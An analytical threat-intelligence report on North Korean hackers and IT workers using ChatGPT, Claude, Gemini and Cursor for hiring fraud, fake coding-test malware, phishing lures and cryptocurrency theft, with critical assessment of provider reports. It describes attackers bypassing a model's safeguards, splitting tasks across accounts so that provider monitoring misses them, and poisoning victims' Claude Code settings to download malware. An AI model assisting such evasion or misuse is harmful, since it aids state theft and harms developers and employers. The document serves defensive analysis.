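In June 2025 a man posing as a Florida software developer applied for a job at Nisos, a company that investigates hiring fraud. Staff interviewed him by video on 24 June, according to Nisos' *Exposing a Fraudulent DPRK Candidate* (2026). Nisos concluded that a chatbot had probably written his CV, which repeated much of the job advertisement. It also suspected that he was getting answers from a chatbot during the interview, because he kept looking at another screen and began several replies with "How can I say?"

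*North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the interviewers then asked him about a recent Florida hurricane they had made up, and he said it had brought minor rain and wind. His answer is good evidence that he didn't live in Florida, but it doesn't show much about whether he was using a chatbot, because anyone bluffing might have said the same. Stalling with phrases like "How can I say?" is also weak evidence of chatbot use, since many people do it when speaking a second language.

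Nisos later got better evidence by working with law enforcement and using the man as an unwitting source for several months, according to its report *Inside a DPRK Employment Fraud Operation*. It sent him a specially prepared laptop, whose camera showed a closet full of other machines. About 40 devices were on the network there, and about 20 were in use. Nisos also learned how the man's team organised itself, and it cites the members' private messages. It reports that they had ChatGPT's suggested answers on their screens during video interviews and practised their accents with specialised apps.

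Nisos' *People, Process, Personas* reports that the team's 22 operatives sent at least 166,893 job applications between December 2024 and September 2025. They received at least 76 offers. Each operative sent nearly 30 applications a day on average, which would be hard without some automation. Team leads pushed for volume, and the operatives used CV generators to tailor applications to each job.

The team received 76 offers from 166,893 applications, or only about one for every 2,200 (0.05 percent). The applications led to more than 21,000 interviews, according to TechRadar's *'These actors are no longer relying solely on traditional cybercrime'*, so the team needed about 280 interviews to get one offer. Nisos puts the share of applications that led to an offer at 0.35 percent, but this seems to be the share of interviews.

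If these were all real interviews, the operatives were very bad at them, even with ChatGPT's help. But the team may have counted every recruiter's call or automated screening. Okta counted far fewer for the wider scheme, with more than 6,500 first interviews by over 130 identities up to mid-2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *North Korean IT workers target healthcare jobs*. Either Okta saw only a small part of the activity or the two companies defined an interview differently. In any case, AI probably helped this team more by making applications easy to produce than by making its applicants convincing.

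Nisos found three ways of doing the work after an offer:

1. An American, whom the team called a "native", posed as the employee while an operative did the work. The two probably split the salary equally.
2. An operative posed as the employee and also did the work.
3. An operative posed as the employee and paid an outsider, called a "bidder", to do the work.

In some interviews, a native also appeared on camera while an operative supplied the technical answers from elsewhere. So the operative is the one with the technical knowledge in the first arrangement but may not need much of it in the third. Nisos doesn't say how common each arrangement was.

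Nisos had unusually good access, but there are reasons to be cautious about its findings. It sells services against hiring fraud, so it benefits when employers worry about such fraud. The application figures probably come from the dashboard where the IT-worker team tracked its own performance, and operatives under pressure to apply may have exaggerated them. The 76 offers also don't show what the team earned, since some may not have led to paid work.

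Nisos has high confidence that the team worked for North Korea, but only moderate confidence that some members were in Taraksan, North Korea. It inferred the location from messages in which at least three members mentioned "Tarak". The team's tools and connections support the link to North Korea because they match those in earlier North Korean cases. Nisos also treats the team's focus on wages over hacking as support, but this is weak evidence, since any job fraudster wants wages.

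### A caller with no technical skills

*The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations* (McKenzie, 2026) describes a different team, with nine active members in the Chinese cities of Shenyang and Dalian. McKenzie, an independent researcher, won the members' trust and was invited to two of the team's Slack workspaces. One was meant only for North Koreans, and the team shared the other with an American who, McKenzie says, placed its members with clients.

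McKenzie followed a new recruit called Jasmine through her first three weeks. She introduced herself as a developer, then corrected herself; she had no technical skills and had never done a job interview. The team had recruited her as a "caller", someone with good spoken English who attends interviews and client meetings while developers do the technical work. Within days it gave her a false identity and had her meet a client's chief executive. Members who already had contracts with that client were to do the technical work.

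ChatGPT produced the entire biography for her persona, including a university, a home address and a five-minute introduction for interviews. The team also used a standard AI prompt to generate work histories. It had a spreadsheet of roughly 1,200 female identities, most of them unfinished. Another sheet held the personal and bank details of three real American women.

If Jasmine had asked a model to explain a client's technical question, she would have looked a lot like the users Anthropic described, although nobody expected her to do any engineering.

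McKenzie also found a case closer to what Anthropic described. Two members were billing a client's customers for work on login software, and one told colleagues that he had no experience with one of the products involved. He may have relied on AI, or he may have been a decent programmer learning a new product at the customer's expense, as honest contractors sometimes do.

Messages in a workspace meant only for colleagues are better evidence than what North Korean workers tell outsiders, because the workers have less reason to pretend there. But McKenzie worked alone and chose which messages to publish, and nobody else appears to have confirmed the findings. The team is probably also more careless than most, since it let in a stranger. McKenzie's account of the roles is more convincing than the claim that an American staffing agency is a front for the team, which is a serious allegation from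 a single researcher.

### Workers in healthcare, sales and marketing

Employers see the workers after they are hired. In 2026, Huntress, a security company that monitors its clients' computers and accounts, identified five likely North Korean workers whom its clients had hired (*Insights into Suspected DPRK Workers*, 2026). They worked in IT, sales and marketing, and what Huntress calls "the medical profession".

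Three of the IT workers worked for an Australian healthcare organisation that already suspected them. Huntress examined six months of account records and found connections through services that North Korean workers had used before. Two of the three had identity documents that seemed to come from the same forger. The photos of their passports were taken eight minutes apart, and their Chinese electricity bills contained links to an Arizona power company.

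Another security company had warned a financial services firm about the fourth worker. This worker's new laptop had apparently arrived at a private home, and within hours somebody had attached a remote-control device to it. Huntress found the fifth, a sales or marketing employee hired 13 days earlier, by searching other clients' computers for similar equipment. This worker had apparently taken a real person's identity and altered the photo on the documents.

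Huntress published a lot of its technical evidence, so its findings are easier to assess than most. It calls the five only "likely" North Koreans because it matched them to traces from earlier cases and did not identify them by name. A search for known equipment also tends to find workers who behave like the ones already caught.

The move into healthcare is less of a change than it sounds. Okta's *North Korea's IT Workers expand beyond US big tech* (2025) had reported a spread into finance, healthcare and other industries a year earlier. The workers still applied for software jobs at healthcare organisations, such as developing mobile apps and electronic record systems, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Healthcare and biotechnology companies were also among the main targets of a group that applied to over 1,100 companies between late 2024 and early 2025, according to Recorded Future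 research reported by The Hacker News.

A sales or marketing job is a bigger departure because it depends more on language than on code, and AI should help a North Korean most with language. The fifth worker used browser tools for English translation and pronunciation, but one worker doesn't establish a trend, and Huntress doesn't report any chatbot use in its cases. Huntress may well have missed it, because these workers often control the employer's laptop from another computer, where they can use a chatbot without the employer's security software detecting it.

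### Who does the technical work?

This evidence fits a division of labour better than an unskilled workforce that depends on AI. McKenzie's team separated callers from developers, and Nisos's team sometimes separated the employee on camera from the person doing the work. The FBI warned in July 2025 that the person who passes an interview may not be the one who does the job. The German Federal Foreign Office and its partners described outsiders who provide identities and attend interviews while North Koreans do the work. Flare's *Inside the North Korean Infiltrator Threat*, based on research with IBM's X-Force security team, describes the workers as skilled professionals.

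But the skilled person isn't always North Korean. In the jobs that the FBI says teams subcontract, a freelancer in South Asia or West Africa does the work and the North Koreans keep most of the salary. Subcontracting gives North Korea another way around the training bottleneck that Anthropic thought AI had removed. A rise in the number of jobs could therefore be due to better models or just to more freelancers.

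Subcontracting is also some evidence against the stronger claim about AI. If a model could supply all the skill a worker lacked, a team would have less reason to share the salary with a freelancer. Yet the FBI saw more subcontracting in 2026, when the models were much better than those Anthropic wrote about in 2025. One explanation is that the teams need people more than skill, since somebody still has to check the model's work, answer colleagues and attend meetings. The freelancers may also use AI, which would let them charge less.

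Anthropic could still be right about some of the developers. The infiltrators learned a lot about how the teams win jobs and divide them up, but they have published much less about how anyone wrote the code, and a developer who pasted every task into Claude might never mention it to colleagues. The evidence for AI's role is much stronger at the hiring stage, where OpenAI, Nisos and McKenzie all found the teams using ChatGPT. It helps a team send far more applications and lets someone like Jasmine pass for an experienced professional, at least until a client asks a technical question.

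## Fake job interviews that infect software developers

In the IT-worker scheme, a North Korean poses as a job applicant. In a related campaign, which security companies call Contagious Interview, North Koreans pose as recruiters and infect the computers of software developers who want the job. In October 2024 Anthropic caught people from this campaign signing up for Claude and banned their accounts before any of them sent a prompt. The campaign continued. By 2026 Microsoft and the security company Expel were describing North Koreans who targeted developers in much the same way, using AI heavily. The ban probably did little more than deny the operators access to one product.

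### How the fake interviews work

According to *North Korea's job interview scam runs both ways* (Zorz, 2026), the operators usually claim to recruit for a plausible AI, blockchain or NFT company. They contact a developer on LinkedIn or a job site and arrange an online interview, usually with a coding test. The test may contain malware, or the recruiter may invent a technical problem and persuade the developer to install something to fix it.

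Coding tests are a normal part of hiring, so a developer has little reason to be suspicious when a recruiter sends code to run. Microsoft describes a process with technical discussions, assignments and follow-ups, much like a real one. By the time the operators ask for anything risky, the developer may have spent hours on the job application.

Attackers can run these fake interviews without a chatbot. Microsoft's *Contagious Interview* (2026) dates the campaign to at least December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT came out. *North Korean hackers infect thousands of devices across 100 countries* (Greig, 2026) reports that security companies have found similar North Korean campaigns against job seekers going back to 2020.

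The fullest official account is a joint advisory of 18 September 2026, which calls the group WaterPlum. Seven agencies from Japan, the United States, Australia and Germany signed it, including the FBI and Germany's foreign intelligence service (gHale (2026) lists them all in *Guidance Issued for North Korean Threat Actor*). They found that the group had infected at least 30,000 devices in more than 100 countries between December 2025 and July 2026. It had also taken money or login details from about 7,000 cryptocurrency wallets.

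*Contagious Interview Campaign Compromises 30,000 Devices, Steals $10.71M in Crypto* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports the agencies' estimate that the group stole at least $10.71 million. If that sum covers the same eight months, the group stole roughly $360 per infected device. The total is less than 1 percent of the $1.46 billion that thieves took from Bybit in 2025.

The campaign is probably worth more to North Korea than the direct thefts alone. According to Greig, the hackers kept their access to victims' devices in the hope that technology companies would hire the victims, which would give the hackers a way into those companies. At least one blockchain company has confirmed that a version of this tactic led to a damaging theft. Other North Koreans have used victims' stolen identity documents to get jobs.

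The campaign also shares people with the IT-worker scheme. The Hacker News reports that the agencies suspect WaterPlum and some of the IT workers belong to the 313 General Bureau of the ruling party's Munitions Industry Department. The agencies found both groups using the same internet addresses to reach laptop farms and to apply for jobs at Japanese cryptocurrency exchanges. Some members of WaterPlum also build websites for paying clients.

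### What Anthropic saw and what it inferred

According to Anthropic's August 2025 report, somebody created four Claude accounts on 22 October 2024. Anthropic's automated systems immediately banned two of them. Nobody returned to the other two, and nobody sent a prompt from any of the four. Whoever created the accounts used internet addresses and domains that Google and the security company Silent Push had linked to North Korea.

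Those addresses and domains are the most likely reason for the automatic bans, because a system can recognise a known address before the user types anything. Anthropic doesn't explicitly say this. It describes the addresses as "previously reported", but it was writing ten months after the event and doesn't say whether the reports predate the accounts. If the reports came out later, something else about the accounts must have triggered the bans, and Anthropic connected the accounts to North Korea afterwards.

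Anthropic presents the case as a success for its automated safety measures, and says it detected and banned the actor before the accounts issued any prompts. This is a little generous, since the automated systems banned only two of the four accounts. Anthropic thinks those bans led the operators to abandon the other two. That is a reasonable guess given the timing, but it means the outcome depended partly on how the operators reacted. Anthropic doesn't explain why its systems left the other two accounts open, or say whether they would have stopped a more persistent user.

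The rest of the case is about what the operators might have wanted. Anthropic's assessment is that they "may have intended" to use Claude to:

- improve the campaign's malware
- write coding tests with malware hidden in them
- write phishing messages for LinkedIn and GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code
- help run the fake interviews
- produce software packages with malware inside

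Anthropic says it based this list on the campaign's established patterns. With no prompts to read, it had little other evidence. The list therefore describes what the campaign does and adds no evidence about what these four accounts were for.

One item on Anthropic's list also looks like hindsight. Anthropic suggests that the operators may have wanted to improve the OtterCookie malware, but a few lines later it writes that the campaign has developed OtterCookie "since" the bans. According to Elastic, a security and search company, outside researchers discovered OtterCookie in December 2024. The operators could already have been working on it in October, but Anthropic more likely compiled the list from what was known about the campaign in 2025.

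The 2026 advisory suggests that the banned accounts may have been meant for ordinary IT work. If some of the people behind the campaign also do web development for clients, and share internet addresses with IT workers who apply for jobs, an account opened from the campaign's addresses could have been meant for fixing a client's website or improving a CV. The bans would still have been justified, because this work would also have earned money for a sanctioned state. But Anthropic would have prevented some ordinary IT-worker activity rather than a malware campaign's use of Claude.

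Anthropic banned the operators before they could do anything with Claude. This was the best possible result for potential victims, but Anthropic learned nothing about what the operators would have done, which is usually a drawback of early bans.

### What the bans achieved

Anthropic says only that the bans "potentially prevented" the operators from using Claude to enhance the campaign. It acknowledges that they later developed new malware and adopted a new way of tricking targets, and that outside researchers have counted more than 140 victims worldwide.

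Anthropic banned the operators to keep them off Claude, and it can't stop them from sending messages on LinkedIn, so those victims don't show that the bans failed. The campaign might have had more victims, or more convincing interviews, if the operators had been able to use Claude. But they had been running it for almost two years before they signed up, so they could clearly manage without these four accounts.

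The campaign probably grew, but comparing the 140 victims with the 30,000 devices in the 2026 advisory can't establish by how much, let alone whether AI was responsible. The first figure is a count of victims from private researchers, who usually see only part of a campaign, while the second is a count of devices from police and intelligence agencies in four countries.

A better test would be whether the operators' work got worse or slower after 22 October 2024. Nobody seems to have published anything on this, and there may have been no change to observe. Anthropic doesn't say how many people work on the campaign or whether it later found others from the same group on Claude. The four accounts could have been one person trying out a new tool.

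The operators also had other models to choose from. In April 2026, Expel described a North Korean group it calls HexagonalRodent, which sends fake coding tests to cryptocurrency developers. Expel's *Inside Lazarus* describes the group's heavy use of generative AI, including ChatGPT and Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. The evidence is fairly strong because Expel had technical records of the group using both tools, according to Help Net Security's *With AI’s help, North Korean hackers stumbled into a near-undetectable attack*.

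HexagonalRodent may be part of Contagious Interview or a closely related group. Expel suspects that it is a subgroup or spin-off of a larger organisation and that its members may have started out as IT workers. Greig describes what is apparently the same activity as a similar campaign with the same strains of malware. So the group's use of ChatGPT shows that people doing this kind of work could get AI from another provider, but it doesn't show that the people Anthropic banned did so.

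The amount stolen is easy to exaggerate here too. Expel found that in three months the group had taken data on wallets worth as much as $12 million. It adds that physical security devices may have protected some of them, so the group could have stolen much less. Greig's article nevertheless says the hackers "stole up to $12 million".

VPNCentral's *AI-assisted Lazarus campaign lures developers with fake coding tests* reports that the group stole data from 2,726 infected systems, and that Cursor told Expel it had blocked the user and the internet addresses involved. Unlike Anthropic, Cursor blocked a user who had already used its product in a working campaign.

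### Coral Sleet's use of AI

Microsoft has published the most detailed claims about AI in this kind of operation, concerning a North Korean group it calls Coral Sleet (formerly Storm-1877). In March 2026 it reported that the group was using AI agents, systems that carry out many steps with tools and little human direction, to prepare its attacks from start to finish. The agents' tasks included creating fake company websites, setting up servers, and testing and deploying malware. The group also used AI coding tools to write and rewrite parts of its malware, and bypassed a model's safeguards to produce some of it.

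Microsoft calls this a "fully AI-enabled workflow", which probably means that Coral Sleet used AI at every step, with people still in charge. In the same post, Microsoft says that people generally keep control of the objectives, the targets and the decision to deploy. It also had not yet seen attackers use AI agents on a large scale, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft warns North Korean threat groups are scaling up fake worker schemes*.

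Some of Microsoft's evidence comes from the malware's code, which contained emoji check marks and chatty comments like those language models often write. These are decent evidence that a model wrote some of the code, but little evidence of uplift, since competent programmers also use models to save time. Microsoft says that Coral Sleet's capabilities grew rapidly and credits AI-assisted development, but it gives no figures for how fast the group worked before.

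By October, Microsoft had placed Coral Sleet among the North Korean groups that use AI most. Since April, the group had been running a process for planting malware in private GitHub repositories (online stores of project code that only invited people can open), according to IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026). Microsoft considers it "highly likely" that Coral Sleet built this process with an AI development platform.

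That judgment is about how the group made its tool. It doesn't mean that an AI system chose or tampered with the repositories by itself, and Microsoft still assesses overall that humans direct the North Korean operations.

IntelFusions doesn't say whose repositories these were, which greatly affects how serious this is. If they belonged to victims, Coral Sleet could use one infected developer to reach colleagues who trust the shared code and would never have answered a recruiter they didn't know. If Coral Sleet set them up and invited job applicants in, they would be a new version of the old coding test. IntelFusions also doesn't say how many people were infected or how much was stolen, so it is hard to tell how well the process worked.

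### Is Coral Sleet behind Contagious Interview?

Coral Sleet and Contagious Interview overlap, but it is less clear that they are the same. The best evidence for a link is the OtterCookie malware. Microsoft found signs of AI-written code in a Coral Sleet sample of it, and a public malware catalogue lists it under Microsoft's separate post about Contagious Interview. Elastic linked other malicious coding tests to Contagious Interview based on their similarity to OtterCookie, similar behaviour and related servers. Coral Sleet also uses job interviews as bait.

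The fake interviews are weaker evidence of which group is behind an attack than the malware is, since other North Korean groups use them too. In June 2026, the group Microsoft calls Jade Sleet posed as recruiters for three fake companies in one week, according to IntelFusions. The malware isn't conclusive either, because groups that share staff and internet addresses may well share code.

There is some weak evidence against linking Coral Sleet to Contagious Interview. The Hacker News lists ten names that researchers use for Contagious Interview, and Coral Sleet isn't one of them, but lists of aliases are often incomplete. In March, Microsoft introduced Coral Sleet alongside Jasper Sleet in its observations on remote IT workers, but the governments' advisory shows that the IT workers and the fake recruiters aren't clearly distinct.

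Coral Sleet is therefore probably a name for at least some of the people behind Contagious Interview. If so, people from a campaign that had failed to get access to Claude in October 2024 were using AI for most stages of their work by March 2026. They may already have been using another company's model when they signed up for Claude. If they were, the bans would not have delayed them.

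## Phishing and target research with ChatGPT and Gemini

North Korean hackers also spy on diplomats, officials and outside experts, often with phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or opening malicious software. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have all described known or suspected North Koreans using AI to research such targets or write to them. The evidence that this happens is good, but none of the three companies has publicly traced a phishing message from a North Korean's conversation with a model to its recipient.

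### Emerald Sleet in 2024

The first public case dates from February 2024, when Microsoft and OpenAI disclosed that five state-linked groups had used OpenAI's models. One was a North Korean group that Microsoft calls Emerald Sleet, which overlaps with Kimsuky. In 2023 this group had posed as universities and charities and written to experts on North Korea, hoping they would reply with their views on foreign policy. The group used the models to find think tanks and experts, draft text that was probably meant for phishing, read up on publicly known software flaws and solve basic technical problems.

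Some phishing emails ask an expert only for an opinion. The expert can reply without opening a malicious file, so antivirus software may have nothing to detect. Because the email only has to be convincing, a language model should help more with this kind of phishing than with the kind that also needs working malware.

Microsoft began with servers and other infrastructure that it already knew the groups used, and passed what it found to OpenAI. The companies disabled the groups' accounts. They had not seen any significant attack that used the models, or any particularly new technique. This finding is about the models of 2023, so it is weak evidence of what a phishing team could do with today's models.

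### The Korean-language accounts on ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a cluster of banned ChatGPT accounts whose users wrote mainly in Korean. OpenAI doesn't say how many accounts there were. The users asked for help with malware and with the systems attackers use to control infected computers. They drafted phishing emails in Korean, often about cryptocurrency, that imitated messages from government bodies or financial companies. They also asked for fake verification pages and for scripts that extract passwords saved in a browser.

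The users also did more routine work. They converted browser extensions from Chrome to Safari, set up private network connections and generated a sample privacy policy for Apple's App Store. They may have been trying to make a malicious app look legitimate, or doing paid work for a client, as some of the North Koreans behind the fake job interviews do.

OpenAI's full October 2025 report doesn't specify what ChatGPT refused to do for the Korean-language users. OpenAI writes that its models "consistently refused outright malicious requests", but this covers all of the report's hacking cases. The report is more specific about a Russian-speaking malware developer, whose direct requests for an exploit and for a keylogger (a program that records what someone types) ChatGPT refused.

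The Korean-language users got ChatGPT to write and debug scripts for extracting saved passwords, so "outright malicious" seems to be a fairly narrow category. Such scripts have legitimate uses, such as security testing, and OpenAI puts many of the cluster's requests in a "gray zone" between innocent and abusive. The users may therefore have gotten most of the help they wanted despite the refusals.

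OpenAI found no evidence that its models gave the users capabilities beyond what was publicly available, but the models could have made their phishing faster or more convincing. If the users were native Korean speakers, though, they needed less language help writing to South Koreans than they would have needed writing to Americans. A model might still have helped the users hide their North Korean phrasing, but OpenAI doesn't mention anyone asking for that.

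### Why OpenAI stopped short of blaming North Korea

Some of OpenAI's indicators overlapped with those in *The Coordinated Embassy Hunt*, which the security company Trellix published in August 2025. Trellix found at least 19 phishing emails sent between March and July that year, mostly to European embassies in Seoul. The senders posed as people a diplomat might expect to hear from. One email invited embassies to an American Independence Day party, another offered the minutes of a meeting of EU political counsellors, and a third requested an interview on behalf of the supposed editor of an invented diplomacy journal.

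The emails led to files that installed malware and gave the attackers full control of the computer. Trellix also recovered at least 54 decoy documents, in languages including Korean, English, Persian, Arabic, French and Russian. These contained no malware and only made the approach look genuine. Many matched real events, such as an annual investment fair in Iran.

Trellix attributed the campaign to Kimsuky, partly because the attackers used servers that investigators had already tied to the group. But about 62 percent of the activity fitted working hours in China's time zone, while 35.5 percent fitted Korea's. The attackers stopped work completely during some Chinese holidays but showed no such clear pattern on Korean ones. Trellix concluded, with medium confidence, that they were working from China or were culturally Chinese. Working from China would not be unusual, since North Korea often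 stations its hackers there.

OpenAI saw the same language, the same two time zones and similar themes. It said this was consistent with what researchers know about North Korean hackers, but that it could not independently attribute the activity. It doesn't explain why in detail, but the evidence it lists is weak. More than 50 million South Koreans also write in Korean, and the two time zones cover China, Japan and both Koreas. The users' apparent locations would not have helped much either, because OpenAI blocks access from North Korea, so any North Korean who gets through will appear to be somewhere else.

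The overlapping indicators may be stronger evidence, but OpenAI doesn't publish them. Even a perfect match would show only that the ChatGPT users were the people Trellix had described, so blaming North Korea would have meant repeating Trellix's attribution.

In the same report, OpenAI had stronger evidence linking a different cluster, whose users wrote in Chinese, to phishing. At least one of them had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. OpenAI reports no such match for the Korean-language users. It also found no evidence that its models had produced the malware in the campaign Trellix studied. Trellix examined the attackers' own online file stores, including their decoys and scripts, and doesn't report any use of AI. The published evidence therefore suggests that the embassy attackers may have used ChatGPT, but not that they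 used it to attack the embassies.

If the Korean-language users belonged to Kimsuky, the group had returned to ChatGPT after the account bans reported in the 2024 disclosure.

### UNC2970's research with Gemini

Google was less hesitant about attribution. Its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes UNC2970 as a North Korean government-backed group that targets the defence industry and poses as corporate recruiters. In late 2025 the group used Gemini to gather public information about major cybersecurity and defence companies and to look up specific technical jobs and their salaries. Google disabled the group's accounts and other assets.

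An engineer at a defence company is more likely to answer a fake recruiter who gets the job title right and offers a believable salary. Knowing employees' roles also helps the attacker choose whom to approach first. Google thinks UNC2970 was collecting material for convincing personas and looking for people who would be easy to compromise.

Google doesn't publish its evidence that these users belonged to UNC2970, or say how many accounts they had or whether they contacted anyone they had researched. It does say whether some other groups in the same report contacted their targets. UNC6418, which Google could not attribute to any country, used Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials, and soon afterwards Google saw the group send phishing messages to all of those accounts. This is much better evidence that the research was useful to the attackers than anything Google has published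 about UNC2970.

Google calls language models "essential tools" for government-backed hackers in research, targeting and writing phishing messages. That seems too strong for UNC2970. Anyone can find job titles and salaries with a search engine, and Google says the group has consistently posed as recruiters. Gemini probably saved it hours of reading, which could add up if it was preparing to approach many companies. Google also says it has not seen state hackers gain any breakthrough capability from AI.

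### Onyx Sleet's lure files

In October 2026, Microsoft reported finding more than 100 PDF lures that Onyx Sleet, also known as Andariel, had created in August and September 2026, each with details tailored to its target. According to IntelFusions, the group used them in a high-volume phishing campaign against South Korean users. Microsoft had the files but not any AI conversations used to produce them. Creation times in the files' metadata showed that the group had produced dozens at a time within minutes, and Microsoft considers it "highly likely" that the files came from an AI platform.

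The finding got a lot of attention in South Korea. Seoul Shinmun's *北 해킹 조직, AI로 몇 분만에 한국 겨냥 피싱 수십개 제작* (2026) and Edaily's *북한 해커, AI로 한국 겨냥 피싱 문서 100여개 만들었다…MS 경고* (2026) both state in their headlines that North Korean hackers used AI to make the phishing documents. Both articles relay Microsoft's analysis, so they don't add independent evidence. Neither headline mentions that Microsoft inferred the use of AI.

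The metadata is strong evidence that nobody typed these files one by one, but weaker evidence of AI use, because ordinary office software can also fill a template with names and employers from a spreadsheet and produce dozens of documents in seconds. A creation time may also record when somebody exported a file rather than when they wrote the text, so a person could spend a month writing 40 letters and then turn them all into PDFs in five minutes.

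The wording of the files would be more informative. A template could explain files that differ only in names and job titles, but a model is much more likely if each file discusses the recipient's own work in different terms. IntelFusions doesn't say how much the files varied. Microsoft had the files and may well have compared them, which could be why it is so confident.

The speed of production matters more than the number of files. A small team could write a hundred files in two months by hand, since that is fewer than two a day. Security software often blocks a file because it matches one seen before, so a group that can replace a whole batch in minutes loses little when defenders block it.

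The attackers who targeted embassies in 2025 seem to have worked differently. Trellix found at least eight sets of duplicate or nearly identical PDFs that the attackers had used in more than one phishing wave. They may have reused documents because new ones took effort to make, or just because the old ones still worked. They were probably a different group from Onyx Sleet, so the comparison is only suggestive.

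Microsoft's figures measure how fast Onyx Sleet made its lures, not how many people received or opened them. The group could have produced more lures with AI and still fooled fewer people if those lures were less carefully written.

### Why each request can look harmless

Like the IT workers' requests for help with code and emails, most of the requests in these cases look ordinary. Journalists also look for experts on North Korea, job seekers ask what defence companies pay, and embassy staff draft invitations. A model that refused such requests would be useless to many honest people, and hackers could go back to using a search engine. Google writes that UNC2970's activity blurred the line between ordinary professional research and reconnaissance for an attack.

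One request is weak evidence that a user works for North Korea. Suppose a provider has 10 million users, 100 of whom work for North Korea. In one month, all 100 ask about salaries at defence companies, and so do 1 percent of the other users. About 100,000 other people have then made the same request, so only about one in 1,000 of those who asked works for North Korea.

Looking at two requests together helps, but perhaps not by much, because honest people who research defence salaries are unusually likely to be recruiters. Suppose that half of the North Koreans and one in 20 of the honest users who asked about salaries also ask for a recruiter's message to an engineer. The provider is left with 50 North Koreans and about 5,000 honest users, so only 1 percent of the remaining accounts are North Korean. If only one in 1,000 of the honest users asked for such a message, about 150 accounts would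 remain in total, few enough to investigate by hand. UNC2970 imitates a real profession, so its requests will tend to resemble that profession's requests however many of them the provider reads.

OpenAI writes that it looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging single exchanges. The Korean-language cluster shows that even reviewing a whole account may not be enough to see the pattern. Each account seemed to stick to one kind of task, so somebody who reviewed only the account that was converting browser extensions would have seen ordinary programming work. The users may have done this to avoid attention, or they may have been colleagues with different jobs. The pattern was clearer across accounts, many of which were active in the same narrow periods.

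The content of a conversation is more useful for identifying misuse when the request is unusual. A request for an email that pretends to come from a government office is harder to explain innocently than a question about salaries, although companies do write fake phishing emails to train their staff. For more ordinary requests, a provider still needs leads from outside the conversation.

### Provider logs and evidence from outside

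OpenAI and Google had the conversations with ChatGPT and Gemini but, as with the IT workers, little evidence of what resulted from them. Microsoft, by contrast, had files from a real phishing campaign and attributed them to Onyx Sleet, a known group, but it had to infer that AI was involved. It has not publicly named the model, which could have been a commercial service or one that the group ran itself.

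A provider may mistake a security tester or a South Korean programmer for a spy, because it sees the request but not the attack. Outside investigators, who have only the attack to examine, may credit a chatbot with text that came from a template or a fast typist. They are also likely to miss AI use that leaves no trace. If Onyx Sleet had saved its PDFs one at a time over several weeks, the metadata would not have pointed to AI, even if a model had written every word.

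This makes it hard to compare groups. Microsoft ranks eight North Korean groups by how far they have adopted AI and places Emerald Sleet last, although it was the only North Korean group in the 2024 disclosure. IntelFusions mentions only possible AI-generated voice and video for it. Emerald Sleet may have fallen behind the others. But it may also be using AI where Microsoft can't easily see it, since AsiaOne's *North Korean hacking group builds AI tools for cyberattacks, report says* (2026) describes evidence that Kimsuky has set up its own language model tools.

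The best evidence would combine the lure files with a provider's logs. The provider could search its logs for distinctive sentences from the files, and a match would show which account was used to write them, when, and how much of the text came from the model. The 2024 disclosure relied on this kind of cooperation: Microsoft supplied the leads, and OpenAI held the accounts. Microsoft also promised then to notify any other provider if it caught a hacking group using that provider's service. That is harder when Microsoft can tell that a file probably came from an AI platform but not which one. It could still send the files to every large provider and ask each to search its logs. Neither Microsoft nor any provider has said publicly whether this happened with Onyx Sleet's lures.

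## Cryptocurrency theft by the group Google calls UNC1069

UNC1069 is a North Korean group that steals cryptocurrency. In November 2025, Google reported that the group had been using Gemini, Google's AI model, to do research, create lures and try to write code that steals funds. A year later, Google found that the group had changed the settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, in victims' software projects so that it downloaded malware. Google could respond to the misuse of Gemini by disabling accounts, but Anthropic can't do much about the misuse of Claude Code that way because the accounts belong to the victims.

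### Who the group is

Mandiant, which Google owns, has tracked UNC1069 since 2018 and suspects with high confidence that it is linked to North Korea. The group used to target traditional finance, but since at least 2023 it has focused on cryptocurrency exchanges, software developers and venture capital funds, according to *UNC1069 Targets Cryptocurrency Sector with New Tooling and AI-Enabled Social Engineering* (Inman and Hernandez, 2026). Google has also called it MASAN and now calls it MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE. *Suspected North Korean hackers rigged victims' Anthropic Claude Code* (Bureau of AI, 2026) lists all three names for the group.

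The group is harder to match to other companies' names. Inman and Hernandez write that UNC1069 overlaps with Bluenoroff, an older label that covers both TraderTraitor and CryptoCore. Google has a separate name for TraderTraitor (UNC4899), so UNC1069 is probably more or less CryptoCore, which Microsoft calls Sapphire Sleet. If so, some of Microsoft's findings are about the same people.

Most of the public evidence about this group's use of AI comes from Google and Mandiant, which are one company. Their later reports add new incidents but don't independently confirm the earlier ones.

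### What the group wanted from Gemini

In November 2025 Google reported that UNC1069 had used Gemini to learn about cryptocurrency, write lures and try to get code for stealing funds. SecurityBrief New Zealand quotes a finding that the group researched where wallet applications keep their users' data.

Google describes the code only as an attempt, so it is unclear whether Gemini produced anything that worked. The research probably helped a little, but wallet companies publish a lot of documentation, so a thief could have found most of the same information with a search engine.

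The questions about cryptocurrency are odd, because the group had been targeting the industry for at least two years by then. A new recruit may have been catching up, or an experienced thief may have been checking something unfamiliar. Like the IT workers' coding questions, these questions are weak evidence that the people asking them lacked knowledge.

Google had direct evidence because it runs Gemini and could see the requests. It disabled the accounts involved, but the group may also have had access to other models. Inman and Hernandez cite a claim by the security company Kaspersky that Bluenoroff, an overlapping group, was using OpenAI's GPT-4o to alter images. Because the claim is about Bluenoroff, it doesn't establish that the people Google banned also had access to OpenAI's models.

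### A video call with a fake chief executive

In the same November 2025 report, Google said the group had gone from saving time with AI to using AI-made lures on real targets. A case that Mandiant investigated and published in February 2026 shows this approach in more detail.

UNC1069 hijacked the Telegram account of an executive at a cryptocurrency company and used it to contact the victim, who worked in financial technology. After building a rapport, the attackers sent a link to schedule a 30-minute meeting. The meeting took place on a fake version of Zoom, where the victim saw what looked like a deepfake of the chief executive of a different cryptocurrency company. The attackers faked a sound problem and gave the victim instructions for fixing it. Following the instructions infected the victim's computer.

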